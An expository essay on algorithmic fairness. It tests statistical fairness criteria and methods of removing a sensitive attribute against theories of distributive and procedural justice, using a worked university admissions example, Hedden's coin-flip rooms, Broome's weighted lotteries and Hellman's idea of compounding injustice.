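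*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives an example of a relational harm that statistics on group outcomes would not show. Employers make applicants for jobs in shops and call centres perform for automated video interviews, but rarely use these tools to hire the engineers who build them. One such tool gave higher scores when researchers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan argues that assessing applicants this way demeans them even if every race and sex gets the same scores.

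### Matching theories to statistical criteria

Several researchers have tried to work out which statistical criterion each theory supports. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) complains that many such attempts rest on a naive reading of the philosophy. Heidari and colleagues are more careful, and their method is to separate what a person gets, a, from what she should get on the basis of things she is accountable for, d. Her advantage is

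u = a − d

Equality of opportunity then requires people with the same d to have the same distribution of u, whatever their circumstances. Under luck egalitarianism, where circumstances and the decision system itself may affect d, people need only have the same rank for d within their type. Different assumptions about a and d produce different criteria:

| Criterion | What people should get (d) | What they get (a) | Theory |
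|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everybody | The decision | Rawls |
| Equalised odds | Their actual outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Predictive value parity, a weak form of calibration | Their prediction | Their actual outcome | Luck egalitarianism |

The table is most useful for showing what each fairness criterion assumes. A university that adopts equalised odds has to treat applicants as accountable for their first-year outcomes, even if lecturers mark some of them down out of prejudice. A university that adopts parity has to assume that all applicants have an equal moral claim to a place.

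The last row is the hardest to accept. More inequalities are unjust under luck egalitarianism than under most theories, yet this mapping pairs it with a criterion that the full prediction meets. That prediction is calibrated, and it admits 12% of group 1. Heidari and colleagues defend the pairing with the example of drunk drivers. The law punishes them for the risk they took, because which of them crash is mostly luck, so a prediction of risk may be a fair measure of what each driver is accountable for. But P's predicted grade depends on her school and her group as well as on her choices.

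Researchers also disagree about how to classify libertarians. Heidari and colleagues interpret them as allowing any accurate use of race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead puts Nozick in a school that favours equal treatment, and reports that computer scientists have often translated equal treatment into statistical parity. Nozick, however, rejected the sort of pattern that parity requires.

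In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) ask when morality requires statistical parity. They distinguish a person's potential at birth, her realised abilities, the measurements of those abilities, and the decision. "Life's bias" is whatever makes groups with equal potential differ in realised ability, such as unequal schools. Measurement bias makes groups with equal abilities differ in their test results. This suggests a simple rule that parity is required if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias has caused differences between them.

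To apply the rule, the university needs a theory of justice that specifies which of life's biases are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. If the habit is more common in one culture than another, a luck egalitarian will think the resulting gap in ability unjust, but many other people will not. The researchers doubt that a gap can be explained by members of one group simply making better choices, because if two groups have the same potential but regularly choose differently, something for which individuals are not responsible must have caused the difference.

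They then use two invented cases to argue against the rule itself. In the first, discrimination has forced one group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies develop a painful and often fatal disorder. Doctors can identify affected babies with certainty before birth and cure them, but the treatment causes monthly migraines. Parity would require the doctors to leave some sick babies untreated or to treat some healthy ones. Nobody could want that, even though injustice caused the difference between the groups.

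In the second case, rescue drones save the most people from a flood if they concentrate on the crowded city centre. One group lives mostly in the suburbs because of harmless preferences, so its members are ten times less likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues think the groups should have more equal chances of rescue, even though injustice didn't cause them to live apart. They admit this case is less conclusive, since equal chances would mean more deaths.

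The medical case depends on treatment harming anyone who doesn't need it. A university place is different because most rejected applicants would have liked one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that an overly demanding course can also harm a student. That is true of some applicants and is a reason to find out who would benefit, but it doesn't show that parity in admissions is as pointless as parity in treating babies.

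Baumann and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, build their framework around benefits for this reason. An institution first specifies how much each combination of decision and outcome helps or harms people, then which groups to compare, then who has an equal claim to benefit. Finally, it chooses a pattern, such as equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency. For equality, the condition is

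E(benefit | J = j, A = 0) = E(benefit | J = j, A = 1)

where E is the average and J is whatever gives people different claims, such as need. Statistical parity is the special case in which everyone has the same claim and a favourable decision helps everyone equally. For equal true positive rates, only people who would succeed have a claim, so a lender can ignore what happens to borrowers who default.

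To show that this matters, Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug. Without it, a patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. With it, she loses nothing if she avoids side effects and 0.8 years if she doesn't. If p is her chance of avoiding them, the drug helps her only if

0.8 × (1 − p) < 0.4

which means that p must be above 0.5. Minority patients have side effects more often, because the people who tested the drug included too few of them in its trials. A hospital that wants equal treatment rates therefore has to treat some minority patients who would be better off without the drug. One with a p of 0.3 would lose 0.56 years on average instead of 0.4. The hospital may also have to refuse majority patients whom the drug would help, and one with a p of 0.6 would lose 0.4 years instead of 0.32. Both groups end up worse off. A maximin rule avoids this.

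The framework covers more theories than its predecessors, but someone has to assign numbers to benefits, and those numbers may be as controversial as any theory of justice. It also leaves out views of justice that are not about how benefits are shared. If two universities distributed benefits identically, the framework would not distinguish between them, even if one had stolen its wealth or its lecturers despised half of their students.

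### Predicting first and allocating afterwards

Kuppler and colleagues think this effort mixes up two questions. They reserve the word "fair" for predictions and "just" for the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A prediction is fair in their sense if its errors are not systematically related to any characteristic of the person, recorded or not. The institution then allocates goods according to a principle such as equality, desert, need or efficiency.

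For example, a university department might predict how often other researchers will cite each academic's work. It could interview the 10% of applicants with the highest predictions because they deserve it, and offer career support to the 10% of its own staff with the lowest predictions because they need it most. The department can use the same kind of prediction for both purposes and has no reason to distort it for either.

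The choice of principle can change who benefits even when everybody agrees on the facts. Kuppler and colleagues imagine two portions of a good and three people, who would gain 2, 3 and 4 units from a portion. Efficiency favours giving the portions to the people who would gain 3 and 4. Equality of final outcomes favours giving them to the people who would gain 2 and 4, because of where each of the three started. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) says that most computer scientists who study fair allocation ignore such starting positions.

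By this standard the residualised prediction is unfair, because it is 4.5 points too high for everyone in group 1 and 4.5 points too low for everyone in group 0. But the university can choose the same students by using the full prediction and openly adding the 9-point bonus for group 1 when it allocates places. P would then know that her expected grade was 59, and the university would have to defend the bonus as a matter of justice instead of presenting it as a statistical correction.

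The separation is incomplete because a university has to decide what to predict. If it wants to help the people who would gain most, it needs to predict how much admission would improve each applicant's life, rather than their grades. Kuppler and colleagues can accept this, since in their scheme the principle determines what to predict. But their claim that there is "little room for moral debate" about predictions holds only after someone has settled the moral question of what to measure. For example, if prejudiced lecturers award the grades, admissions based on predicted grades will reflect that prejudice even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

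*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* goes further and denies that fairness is a property of a prediction model, since the same prediction can lead to different decisions. The two sides disagree partly about the word "fair". Both agree that a good prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Recent philosophers have not settled whether the prediction can be judged on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu argued in 2025 that a score may mean the same thing for Black and white people, or for men and women, but different things for other groups those people belong to. Only a perfectly accurate score avoids this. Kuppler and colleagues likewise say that checking errors group by group cannot guarantee fair predictions.

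In the same year, Babic and Johnson King proposed that fairness requires equal care for each group. Their evidence of unequal care is a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. At the university, a false positive is a student who gets in and fails, and a false negative is an applicant who is turned away but would have passed. For every false positive, the number of false negatives is roughly:

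| Prediction | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 | 140 |
| Residualised | 175 | 11 |

The university seems far less concerned about turning away good applicants from group 1 when it uses the full prediction, and the reverse seems true when it uses the residualised prediction. Babic and Johnson King rightly treat such differences only as initial evidence. Under the full prediction, the university takes the same risk on any two applicants with the same expected grade. The ratios differ because fewer members of group 1 reach the cut-off, which need not mean that anyone cares less about them.

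### Equality that helps nobody

The cancer drug is an example of levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Derek Parfit based a well-known objection to egalitarianism on this in the 1990s. If inequality is bad in itself, then a loss to the better off that reduces it is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains. Many people find that absurd. Prioritarians avoid the problem because they see nothing good in such a loss.

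Egalitarians can reply that the loss makes things better in one respect but worse overall, since welfare matters too. Parfit also recognised a "deontic" kind of egalitarian, who objects to how an inequality came about and not to the inequality itself. Someone who wants to remove the effect of A because discrimination caused it can take this position without approving of losses that benefit nobody.

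Computer scientists may cause such losses without holding any theory of justice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the usual fairness methods amount to "strict egalitarianism by default". Developers set a system to close a gap between groups while keeping its overall accuracy as high as possible. A cancer screening system that finds a larger share of the cancers in one group than in another can close the gap partly by missing more cancers in the first group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies fairness constraints that make some subgroups significantly worse off.

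Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that are not needed for someone else's gain, so whether their criticism applies to the university depends on how many places it has. If one place is left, giving it to P means refusing Q, which is not levelling down. If there is room for everyone who reaches the cut-off of 62, residualising admits 267 more of every 1,000 applicants from group 1 than the full prediction does, and 344 fewer of every 1,000 from group 0. Those 344 refusals do not help group 1, because the university could instead admit 73% of group 0 and 38% of group 1, including both P and Q.

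This is close to what Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. They would replace the demand for equality with a minimum rate for every group, and improve the results of any group below it. Here the minimum would be 38%. A relational egalitarian might still worry about a profession in which group 0 outnumbered group 1 by nearly two to one. The university could raise group 1's rate to match group 0's 73%, but about 17% of the students it admitted from group 1 would then fail their first year.

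One reply to the claim that the 344 refusals help nobody is that a degree is partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how many others have one. If employers hire only the graduates with the best grades, admitting 344 more people from group 0 gives P more rivals for a job. Whether that harm is large enough to justify the refusals is an empirical question. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that developers of fair algorithms do not currently do the measurement or analysis needed to answer such questions, and conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

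## Testing an adjusted decision against theories of fair procedure

Under theories of distributive justice, whether the university is fair depends on who gets its places and what happens to them afterwards. Under theories of procedural justice, it depends on how the university chose. Someone who cares only about procedure could accept an admission rate of 12% for group 1 if the university used a fair procedure, and could object to a rate of 38% for both groups if it didn't.

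### Does a fair procedure make its result fair?

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice needs a separate standard for the right result and a procedure that always reaches it. If several people want equal shares of a cake, the person who cuts it can take the last piece, which gives him a reason to cut equally. Imperfect procedural justice also has a separate standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but even a careful one sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no separate standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the distribution of money at the end is fair, whatever it is. *Procedural justice* (2015) gives the simpler example of a lottery in which every ticket has the same chance.

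Lending is an imperfect procedure if the right result is that everyone who would repay gets a loan. Admissions are imperfect too, if places should go to the applicants who would earn the best grades. If places should instead go to the applicants with the highest U, residualising would be a perfect procedure in the admissions example, because U is exactly the difference between an applicant's mark and their group's average. With real data, it would be imperfect.

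A fair process guarantees a fair result only in pure procedural justice. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Likewise, a university can apply its formula honestly to everyone and still turn away the person who should have got the place.

Some people think of admissions as pure procedural justice. On this view, the university announces an exam, everyone sits it, and the winners are entitled to their places just as the winner of a race is entitled to the prize. Rawls attaches two conditions to pure procedural justice that make this view hard to defend. The procedure must take place against a background of just institutions, which rules out the exam if group 1 had worse schools for unjust reasons. The procedure must also actually be carried out, because almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, and that possibility does not make it fair.

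The second condition is awkward for anyone who defends counterfactual fairness by saying that P gets the place she would have won if her group had made no difference, because nobody held that competition. They have to appeal to a separate standard instead, such as that the person with the highest U should win, and for that they need a theory of distributive justice.

Rawls adds that people's entitlements depend on what they did under the public rules. If the university announced that the highest marks would win and then switched to residualising after the exam, Q can complain. He can't make that complaint if the university announced the adjustment before he applied.

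An imperfect procedure can also be judged by who bears its mistakes. According to *Fair Equality of Chances*, people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal results should have the same prospects, regardless of their group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a similar principle. The university still has to say what justifies unequal results. If expected grades do, two applicants with an expected grade of 62, one from each group, should have the same prospects, but the residualised prediction admits only the one from group 1.

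### Impartial treatment as all that fairness requires

Many people would say that the university owes its applicants only impartial treatment. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams treats them fairly, even if one team wins every match because its owners are richer. We might want to limit what owners can spend, but we wouldn't ask the referee to award the other team extra goals. On this view, the university treats applicants fairly once it has stopped group membership from influencing its predictions, and any remaining inequality is a matter for schools, taxes and employers.

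Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedural fairness from distributive justice in this way, and argues that the procedural fairness of a computation depends on a single formal criterion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers an analogy for this separation. A city wants to reduce traffic by charging drivers at rush hour, but the charge falls hardest on poor people. Hedden thinks the city would do better to keep the simple charge and cut income tax for low earners than to abandon the charge or write complicated exemptions into it. Similarly, a society could let universities predict grades as well as they can and spend more on group 1's schools.

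This position is attractive because it makes an institution responsible only for what it controls. It also explains why a lender is not at fault just because more people in one group repay.

Its weakness is that the tax cut may never come. If every institution treats group 1 impartially and leaves the inequality for someone else to fix, group 1 can lose at every stage. Defenders can reply that this is a complaint against the government. I think they are right that it doesn't show the university is partial, but the university may still have a duty to reduce an injustice when it can do so without giving up much. People who agree about that duty may disagree only about whether to call it a duty of fairness.

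Impartiality also doesn't determine which prediction the university should use, because each is impartial under a different standard of who counts as equal. With the averaged prediction, the university treats applicants alike if they have the same mark. With the residualised prediction, it treats them alike if they are the same distance from their group's average, and with the full prediction, if they have the same expected grade.

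### The same mark and a different decision

Suppose an applicant from group 0 gets 66 marks, exactly the same as P. His residualised prediction is 58.5 and hers is 63.5, so the university refuses him and admits her. We can see why by writing the residualised prediction in terms of the mark:

60.5 + 0.5U = 25.5 + 0.5X + 5A

A method meant to remove the influence of group therefore awards 5 points for belonging to group 1, equivalent to 10 marks in the exam. For applicants with at least 63 marks but less than 73, the result depends only on group. This range includes 38% of the applicants from group 0 and 29% of those from group 1.

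The rejected applicant can accurately say that he did as well as P and that the university turned him down because of his group. That complaint may also matter in law. He would have no such complaint under averaging out, because he and P both get 61 and the university rejects them both.

Supporters of residualising reply that equal marks do not show equal achievement. Golfers of different abilities play with handicaps, and few people think these favour the weaker players unfairly. But a golfer's handicap is based on her own past rounds, whereas P's 10 marks are based on her group's average.

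### Treating people as individuals

Benjamin Eidelson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen have both tried to define what it means to treat someone as an individual. Eidelson's account, which the landlord example illustrated earlier, requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used her freedom to shape her life, and respecting her ability to make choices. Residualising doesn't clearly violate this, because P's mark still counts and the adjustment concerns conditions she didn't choose. The university would violate it if it had evidence of what P herself had done, such as a record of her coursework, and let the group average outweigh that evidence.

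Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that everyone who judges people relies on generalisations. Even an exam mark predicts P's grade only because earlier students with similar marks earned similar grades. In his view, treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics about their groups. If the aim is to forecast grades, the full prediction therefore meets this standard best, because it uses both the mark and the group. Deleting the group or averaging it out discards relevant information. Most people mean the opposite when they ask an institution to ignore race and treat them as individuals.

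An adjustment by group average does badly on Lippert-Rasmussen's test if the university could easily learn more about each applicant. Suppose half of group 1 attended adequate schools and lost 5 marks because they belonged to the group, while the other half attended poor schools and lost 15. Two members, one from each kind of school, get 66 marks. Residualising credits both with 10 marks, the group's average loss, although neither lost that amount, and admits both with a prediction of 63.5. If the university looked at their schools, it would predict 61 for the applicant from the adequate school and refuse her, and predict 66 for the applicant from the poor school and admit her.

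People's objections to group-based predictions may not be about individual choice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two imaginary tools for predicting reoffending. One uses income and postcode, and the other uses heart rate and stress hormones that indicate an impulsive temperament. Neither uses information about how a person deliberates, and nobody chooses their hormone levels, but many people will find the second tool less troubling.

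### Claims and lotteries

All the rules so far give the last place outright to either P or Q. John Broome's 1990 account of fairness can favour drawing lots. Some reasons for giving someone a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. The university's wish to do well in league tables may be a reason to choose Q, but it doesn't give Q a claim. Need, merit and desert can all give people claims. According to Broome, fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength".

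If P and Q have equal claims and there is one place, the only perfectly fair course is to give it to neither. That would be a waste, and Broome accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh fairness. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a lottery is next best because it treats the candidates equally in their chances, though not in the result. If P's claim were slightly weaker than Q's, it would be odd for her chance to drop from a half to nothing, so Broome recommends a weighted lottery.

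Other philosophers also think a theory of fairness should count the waste as unfair. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, imagine that Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. On Broome's account, paying them 10 and 30 is no fairer than paying them 5 and 15, which leaves 20 unused. Wintein and Heilmann add a requirement that people receive as much of what they are owed as possible, which rules out the second division.

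Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn Broome's idea into a rule for algorithms. If cᵢ is the strength of a person's claim and wᵢ is her chance of selection, the rule requires

wᵢ > wⱼ whenever cᵢ > cⱼ

wᵢ > 0 whenever cᵢ > 0

A simple way to meet both conditions is to divide each person's claim by the sum of everyone's claims. P's chance of getting the last place then depends on what gives an applicant a claim:

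| Source of the claim | P's claim | Q's claim | P's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the place and being able to benefit | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Probability of passing the first year | 87% | 97% | 47% |
| Expected grade, in points above the pass mark of 50 | 9 | 15 | 38% |
| Residualised prediction, in points above 50 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 56% |

In each row the university would have to defend both the source of the claim and the scale. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood objected in 2015 that nobody can calculate such weights. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation faces similar measurement problems. A lottery at least makes mistakes less harmful. A ranking by expected grade gives P no chance, whereas in the table her chance varies only between 38% and 56%.

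They also argue that the data are too uncertain to justify always choosing the highest score. In one census data set, 95% of people had the same recorded characteristics as others in both the high-income and the low-income class. A strict ranking also does more damage when many institutions use it. If five universities all apply the same residualised rule, the same 62% of applicants get no offer from any of them. If each university instead admitted 38% by a separate lottery with equal chances, only 9% would get no offer. This danger is realistic, since Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of America's 100 largest companies use the same supplier of hiring software.

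Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible when claims are very unequal. If a medicine could save either one person's life or another's little finger, it would be wrong to run even a one-in-a-thousand risk of saving the finger instead of the life. Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't require a lottery in such cases, because satisfying the much weaker claim would itself be seriously unfair. When claims are very unequal, satisfying the stronger one can be fairer than holding a lottery. Drawing lots suits P and Q better, because both would probably pass.

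Broome's lottery differs from the one that Nilforoshan and colleagues derived from counterfactual fairness. Their lottery gave everyone the same chance, whatever their test score. It would violate the first of Jain and colleagues' conditions if scores affected the strength of people's claims.

### Coins in two rooms

So far the complaints have come from individuals, but most of the public argument about algorithms has been about differences between groups. Hedden argues that a difference in error rates, like the one found for COMPAS, does not show that a procedure was unfair. He uses an example in which nobody could suspect unfairness.

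Everyone gets a random coin labeled with its probability of landing heads. People then go at random to one of two rooms. We have to predict whose coin will land heads. The best method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. This method ignores which room someone is in, and the label is the only relevant fact.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate. In room A, 9 of the first 12 people and 1 of the other 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. Each room therefore has 10 heads among 20 people, but almost everything else differs:

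| What a criterion requires to be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate (tails, but predicted heads) | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate (heads, but predicted tails) | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
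| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads (statistical parity) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Hedden concludes that ten of the eleven criteria he considers are not necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair predictor can violate them. The predictor in his coin-flip example does satisfy the eleventh, calibration within groups. In each group, people with a score of 0.75 get heads 75% of the time, and the same is true of every other score.

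The differences arise because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close calls. They don't depend on the groups having different success rates, which is the usual explanation for conflicts between criteria, or on the use of coins. Hedden points out that randomly assigning borrowers to two rooms could produce similar differences with any calibrated prediction of loan defaults. The borrowers may have suffered injustice earlier in life, but the prediction isn't unfair to anyone because of the room they were assigned to.

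Hedden acknowledges that room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't affect people's coins, whereas race affects many of the inputs to a prediction. He accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence that something has gone wrong. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness. His main argument for requiring it is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it.

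In a variation relevant to removing a sensitive attribute, Hedden supposes that the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A lands heads 10% of the time and every coin in room B 30% of the time. To give calibrated scores, we have to use the room. If we give every coin a score of 0.2 instead, that score corresponds to a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. Hedden would rather drop the ban on using group membership than give up calibration.

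On that view, averaging out and residualising both produce unfair predictions in the admissions example, because people with the same score have a higher expected grade in group 0 than in group 1. But Hedden is writing about predictions, and he allows that a fair prediction may need to be used with different cut-offs for different groups. Using the full prediction with cut-offs 9 points apart would admit the same people as residualising, as it did with the 9-point bonus.

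### Replies to Hedden

Hedden's critics have mostly accepted his example but questioned what follows from it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of one reply, according to which the criteria are not necessary for every system but may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. That is possible, because a criterion that is pointless for coins could still matter where decisions affect people's lives and groups have unequal histories. But showing that it does matter there requires a moral argument about those decisions.

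A defender of equalised odds can also revise the criterion so that Hedden's predictor no longer violates it. Under the original version, a prediction of heads is mistaken if a coin labelled 0.75 happens to land tails. The revised version instead classifies people by their chances at the time of the prediction, so a heads person is someone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads. Hedden's predictor then classifies everyone correctly in both rooms, and the differences in the table are due to how the coins happened to land.

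At the university, whether a prediction satisfies this version of the criterion depends on what makes an applicant qualified. If being qualified means having an expected grade of at least 62, the full prediction makes no mistakes. The residualised prediction admits all the qualified applicants from group 1 but only 53% of those from group 0. It also admits 30% of the unqualified applicants from group 1 and none from group 0. If being qualified means having a U of at least 3, the residualised prediction makes no mistakes, and the full prediction admits every qualified applicant from group 0 but only 30% of those from group 1. Supporters of either prediction can therefore accept the criterion and argue that the other prediction violates it.

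In 2021, Robert Long also rejected equal false positive rates as a requirement of fairness. One reason to doubt the requirement is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If ten people whose coins never land heads join room A, its false positive rate falls from 30% to 15%, although nothing has changed for the three people with wrong predictions. Deborah Hellman made a more modest proposal in 2020, that unequal ratios between the two error rates are possible evidence of unequal concern. Babic and Johnson King later treated them in much the same way, and Hedden's argument does not refute Hellman's proposal. In the coin example, the suspicion of unequal concern is mistaken, since the cut-off is 0.5 in both rooms.

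Others have looked for criteria to replace or reconcile the old ones. Benjamin Eva suggested in 2022 that the gap between the groups' average predictions should equal the gap between their actual averages. The coin predictor passes, with an average of 0.5 in each room. Of the university's predictions, only the full one passes, because the others shrink the 9-point gap. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to make the competing standards compatible. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker form of calibration called Spanning. A predictor can satisfy both Spanning and equalised odds even when the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. This removes one mathematical conflict, but a weaker criterion also rules out fewer unfair predictors.

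### Which inputs people consider fair

Another approach is to ask the public which information an institution may use. In 2018 Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people about the kinds of question in the COMPAS questionnaire, such as those about a defendant's criminal history and his friends' criminal records. Respondents considered much more than discrimination. Eight properties of an input mattered to them, including whether it was relevant, whether it was reliable and whether the defendant had chosen it. The researchers could use a respondent's views on these properties to predict with more than 85% accuracy whether that respondent would call the input fair.

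In related work the same year, they measured the fairness of a process by the share of people who approved of every input it used. This is a demanding standard, because even if 90% of people approve of each of a model's ten inputs, it is possible that nobody approves of all ten. The researchers also asked whether people would change their minds if they learned that an input made predictions more accurate or increased the differences between groups.

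These surveys are a useful record of what people thought, but they are poorly suited to judging removal methods. A respondent who objects to the use of race would object to residualising, which needs each applicant's race to calculate the adjustment. The same respondent might approve of a model that omits race and relies on proxies for it. A list of inputs also doesn't show how a model uses them, which could differ between groups.

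### Whether models give consistent reasons

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, tested for this in credit decisions. They paired each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same actual outcome and the most similar finances. For each member of the pair, they calculated how much every input had raised or lowered the model's prediction compared with a common reference point. They scaled each list of contributions to a length of 1, which gives two vectors, g and g̃, and scored the difference as

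½ × ‖g − g̃‖

A score of 0 means the inputs contributed in the same proportions, and a score of 1 means they contributed in exactly opposite ways. The researchers were most interested in pairs who got the same decision for different reasons, because tests of group outcomes cannot detect them.

Their best evidence comes from American mortgage records for 2024, with race as the sensitive attribute. One model, which they had trained to hide race from a second model, had error rates that differed by only half a percentage point between white and non-white applicants. Even so, 53% of applicants got the same decision as their match for different reasons. For a model with no fairness training the share was 51%. When the researchers trained a model to give consistent reasons as well, the share fell to 1%, with a small loss of accuracy. (They give two figures, 0.16 and 0.26, for the average difference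 in reasons that remained.)

In old German credit data, one adjusted model gave 92% of applicants the same decision as their match, but for different reasons. This is the most striking figure, but it is less persuasive because the model hadn't passed the group test: its error rates still differed between men and women by 18 percentage points.

A difference in contributions also doesn't prove that a model applied different rules. Suppose a lender's formula gives equal weight to income and to years at the same address. Two applicants are both 5 units above the reference point on income, but on years at the same address one is 5 units above it and the other is 5 below. Their contributions are (5, 5) and (5, −5), which gives a score of 0.71, although the lender used the same formula for both. Popoola and Sheppard match people on their finances but not on inputs such as neighbourhood, so some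 of the differences they found could have arisen this way. They acknowledge that imperfect matches can leave a difference even when a model treats the groups identically.

### Explanation, voice and appeal

Psychologists who study procedural justice have long thought that fairness involves more than applying one rule to everybody. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people tended to think a procedure was fairer if they had some control over how their case was presented. Gerald Leventhal's 1980 list of criteria for fair procedures included consistency, but also the chance to correct bad decisions and some representation for the people affected. No method of removing a sensitive attribute provides this control, correction or representation, and residualising makes some of these harder to provide.

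The choice of method affects how easily the university can explain its decision to Q. If it averages out, it can tell him that he got 70 marks and needed 68. If it residualises, it has to tell him that he got 70 and needed 73, while applicants from the other group needed 63. He will want to know why the thresholds differ by 10 marks, and an honest answer requires the university to publish the group averages and defend them.

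P's result also depends on other applicants' marks. Suppose the university admits the top 38% of each group, and the other members of group 1 each score 5 marks more than expected. The mark P needs then rises from 63 to 68, and she loses her place even though her exam paper is the same. She could not have anticipated this, and she can't check it without everyone else's marks.

Appeals could correct some of the mistakes that come from using group averages. The applicant from group 0 with 66 marks might have attended one of the poorest schools in the country, and a panel could hear his evidence and give him the same 10 marks as P. But an applicant from group 1 who went to an excellent school has no reason to appeal against a credit she didn't need, so appeals would mainly correct adjustments that were too small. If the number of places is fixed, each successful appeal also takes a place from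 someone who was not at the hearing.

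## Using evidence that past injustice has shaped

A panel may give an applicant 10 extra marks because of his school even if it thinks the exam judged him accurately. He may know less than applicants with higher marks, but the panel may think it wrong to hold this against him if officials unjustly underfunded his school.

The panel cares about how the evidence came about, even if it is accurate. This differs from the complaint that a sensitive attribute affects the prediction. The applicant belongs to group 0, so his group did not lower his mark. Conversely, disability can affect a prediction without any injustice, as when poor eyesight makes someone a less safe driver.

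### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, revived this idea from a 1969 American ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, then applied it to predictions. Someone compounds an injustice if they meet two conditions:

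- They take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as their reason for acting.
- Their action makes the harm from the injustice worse.

For example, Amy's partner abuses her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. If a life insurer charges her more because of the abuse, it adds a financial loss to her injuries. Aliyah went to an unjustly underfunded school and lacks the skills that employers want. An employer might reject her for lacking those skills without knowing anything about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because her lack of skills is an immediate effect of it and the employer chose to select on skills.

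The first condition excludes some harmful actions. A shop that opens near a competitor struggling after a robbery may worsen the robbery's effects, but it does not compound the injustice unless the robbery or the competitor's difficulties were a reason for opening.

Better data can solve only part of the problem. If sexist managers underrate women in performance reviews, more accurate measurement would help. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes a similar error in an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending to estimate medical need, although hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. But more accurate measurement would not help Aliyah, because she does lack the skills and a better test would confirm that.

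Choosing different inputs may not help either. Hellman imagines a lender that replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status because job discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay. Discrimination may have affected all three, since low pay makes it harder to keep up with bills and may make it harder to marry.

Hellman treats compounding injustice as a reason against an action, which other reasons can outweigh. For example, someone may leave a violent partner even if the partner's violence results from childhood abuse. In hiring and admissions, the principle may help only people who are slightly less qualified than their rivals. The reason is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused a disadvantage, and Hellman does not require proof that it did.

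### Is compounding a separate wrong?

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that concerns other than compounding injustice make Hellman's examples persuasive. Amy is already badly off, so charging her more would be troubling even if bad luck had caused her injuries. The insurer also seems to accept domestic abuse by treating it as just another number. To show that this second concern doesn't depend on compounding, Eidelson imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about Black applicants. American racism has hardly harmed her, so there is little injustice to compound, but the rejection seems objectionable in the same way.

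Eidelson then describes a case without this second concern. A state gives prisoners a personality test before deciding whom to release early. One prisoner does badly because he suffered child abuse, but the trait the test measures would predict violence even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation. Hellman disagrees, and has suggested that their intuitions may simply differ.

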